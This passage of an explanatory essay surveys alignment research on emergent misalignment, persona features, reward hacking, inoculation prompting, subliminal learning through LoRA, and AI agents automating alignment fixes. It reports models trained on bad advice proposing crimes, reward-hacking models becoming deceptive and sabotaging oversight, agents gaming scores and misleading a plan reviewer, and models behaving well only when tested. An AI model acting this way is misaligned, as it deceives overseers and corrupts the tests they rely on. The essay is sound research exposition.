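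Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training data other than insecure code can also cause it. They trained each version of GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice from one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong advice made the model slightly more misaligned than training on absurd advice did.

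A hypothetical example shows how training a model in one field can change its behaviour in others. Suppose a model's tendency to behave badly in a field is the sum of two numbers, one that applies to every field and one specific to that field. All the numbers start at 0. A developer trains the model on bad code until its tendency to write bad code reaches 1. Each training step changes the general number and the number for code by the same amount, so both end at ½. The model's tendency to give bad medical or legal advice is now also ½. The developer then trains it on good medical advice until its tendency to give bad medical advice returns to 0, which lowers the general number and the number for medicine by ¼ each.

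| | Bad code | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on bad code | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| After training on good medical advice | ¾ | 0 | ¼ |

The correction also improves the legal advice, but most of the bad behaviour in code remains, and a test with only medical questions would not detect it.

The OpenAI researchers found something that behaves a little like a single number for general badness, although a real model has no such number. They used a program that breaks the model's activity down into features, as in circuit tracing. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They added each of these to the activity of the original GPT-4o to see whether it began to misbehave, and subtracted the promising ones from the badly behaved models to see whether the models improved.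 Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest seemed to represent a toxic character, or *persona*.

This suggests that the model became more like the sort of character who would give bad advice, instead of learning only to give bad advice about cars. Some evidence for this comes from models that reason in writing, which sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona after similar training. The researchers also produced the effect by rewarding wrong answers without showing the model any examples. A reward contains very little information, so they think the model probably already had a representation of such a character.

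Interpretability research has therefore identified part of the mechanism, and the interventions support that finding. It has not explained why training strengthens the toxic persona instead of a separate habit of giving bad advice about cars. It also did not allow anyone to predict the effect, because the researchers found the feature by comparing models before and after the training that caused it. The feature may help them notice the next case sooner, since it sometimes became active before the model's answers showed anything wrong.

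The damage was also surprisingly easy to undo. About 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour of the model trained on insecure code, and good examples from an unrelated field could work too. This is very encouraging for correcting misbehaviour, although the researchers measured success on only 44 questions. Prevention seems harder, since Tice and colleagues found that their stories about well-behaved AIs didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment.

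### The same act with a different meaning

Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code presented as educational, and these models did not become misaligned. The code was still insecure, so the difference must have come from the surrounding text. The persona explanation fits this result well, because a lecturer who shows students a security flaw isn't a malicious character.

This matters for *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what people wanted. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, and tests the program on three lists. The model writes a program that recognises those three lists and prints the right answers. This gets full marks, so training makes the model more likely to do it again. The model might learn only that this trick works on this kind of test, or it might learn to cheat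 more generally. When Miles Wang and colleagues trained a model on reward hacking in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage people's oversight of it, though it did not become broadly malicious.

Developers can try to prevent this with *inoculation prompting*, in which they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, such as an instruction to pass the tests by any means. Cheating then follows an instruction, so the model learns to cheat when asked, and the developers leave the request out when people use the model. Tice and colleagues count the method among the best current defences against emergent misalignment.

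Asking a model for behaviour one wants to avoid is similar to letting a child play the thief in a school play. The dog in the earlier example would learn the same thing from a biscuit whatever its trainer said, but the same action and reward can teach a language model different lessons depending on the text around them. Developers can use this to steer a model, but they also have to consider what each of millions of training examples implies about the character acting in it. Requesting the unwanted behaviour may also leave the model more willing to cheat for anyone who asks.

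### A preference hidden in numbers

A careful reader of the insecure code could have seen that something was wrong with the training data, but in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a reader would see nothing wrong. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on these lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the cat.

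Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when this happens, using 10,000 lists for each animal. The effect depended heavily on a common shortcut in training called LoRA. A grid of weights that connects 4,000 units to 4,000 others contains 16 million numbers. LoRA leaves this grid, W₀, as it is, and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

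W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the addition, and the *rank* r sets how thin the grids are. At rank 8, B and A together contain 64,000 numbers, and training adjusts only these. A preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at all. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

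It also depended on the line at the start of a conversation that states the model's identity. The following results are for a student model whose teacher favoured wolves, at the rank that worked best for each training method. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

| The line in training said the model was | The line in the test said it was | Answers that mentioned a wolf |
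|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its real name | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% |

Someone who tested the last student only under its real name would have concluded that it had no tendency to mention wolves. Yet the same student mentioned wolves nearly every time when the line gave its name as ChatGPT and its maker as OpenAI.

The researchers traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the opening line. When they switched on LoRA's addition only at that word, students trained with that line still showed most of their preference for cats or eagles. When they switched it off there and left it on everywhere else, the preference almost vanished. Nief and colleagues say it is still unclear why learning to predict another model's digits should store a preference for an animal at that word. One proposal is that words and numbers are entangled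 inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 slightly more likely, and training a student on that number makes "owl" more likely in turn.

The effect is so fragile that it may not pose much practical danger. But calling it an artefact of LoRA goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service adjusts the weights. The experiments still show that people can read all of a model's training data without knowing what the model will learn from it.

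### AI systems that correct other AI systems

If developers often can't foresee what a model will learn from training, they need to be good at correcting it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known faults of small language models, such as flattering the user, making things up and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, a team of five agents read the literature, came up with a training method to remove it, tried the method for half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

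The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before and 80% after, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the *geometric mean* of the shares of the gap closed, which is lower when results are uneven. With two tests, for example, a method that closes 64% of the gap on one and 4% on the other scores √(0.64 × 0.04) = 16%, although the ordinary average is 34%. A method that closes 25% on both scores 25%. This makes it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of one test. When the agents had only one test, their methods didn't carry over to others.

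The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They didn't eliminate the faults. In two runs on flattery, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents also did better than the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, usually within a working day. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But it does show that the agents succeeded by trying many methods and measuring the results. Starting from a human expert's idea made no noticeable difference.

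In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, using about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 scores 72%. So a weaker system can usefully help correct a stronger one. Even after Anthropic's full training, the model is still some way short of perfect on these well-known faults.

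Chen and colleagues found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the methods they reported came from cheating.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the research needed to make AI safe has no clear test of success, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that nobody can detect, even without trying to deceive anyone. People would then believe they had a safe system when they didn't. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing faults for which good tests already existed, and they accept that their results may not apply to faults without such tests. They also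 didn't check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

### How much control people have

People can keep specific facts out of a model's training quite reliably, and they can make known kinds of misconduct considerably rarer. They are much worse at predicting everything a model will learn from its training text. They therefore control its behaviour mainly by correcting faults, which requires tests that reveal those faults.

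Better tests can therefore help more than better training. Suppose a system has 100 bad habits and its developers have tests for 80 of them. If training removes nine in ten of the habits they can test for, 28 remain: 8 of those, plus the 20 they have no tests for. Training that removes 19 in 20 would leave 24. Keeping the original training but finding tests for ten more habits would leave 19.

Pei Wang was right that nobody can guarantee the result of an education. The experiments support his view that experience largely shapes conduct, but not his view that good education requires a theory of how the system learns. Most of these researchers tried a lesson and saw what happened, as Turing expected the teacher of his child machine to do. Knowing about the system's inner workings helped them explain what had gone wrong with the toxic persona, but 200 good examples would have worked just as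 well for someone who had never heard of that persona.

Muehlhauser's objection remains largely untested. The small models in these experiments had little ability to recognise and resist correction, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Correcting a system by trial and error depends on tests that show how it normally behaves. If a more capable system behaved well only when it recognised a test, as some models in the earlier experiments seemed partly to do, its developers would keep correcting it and see its scores improve, but they could be wrong about how much control they had.
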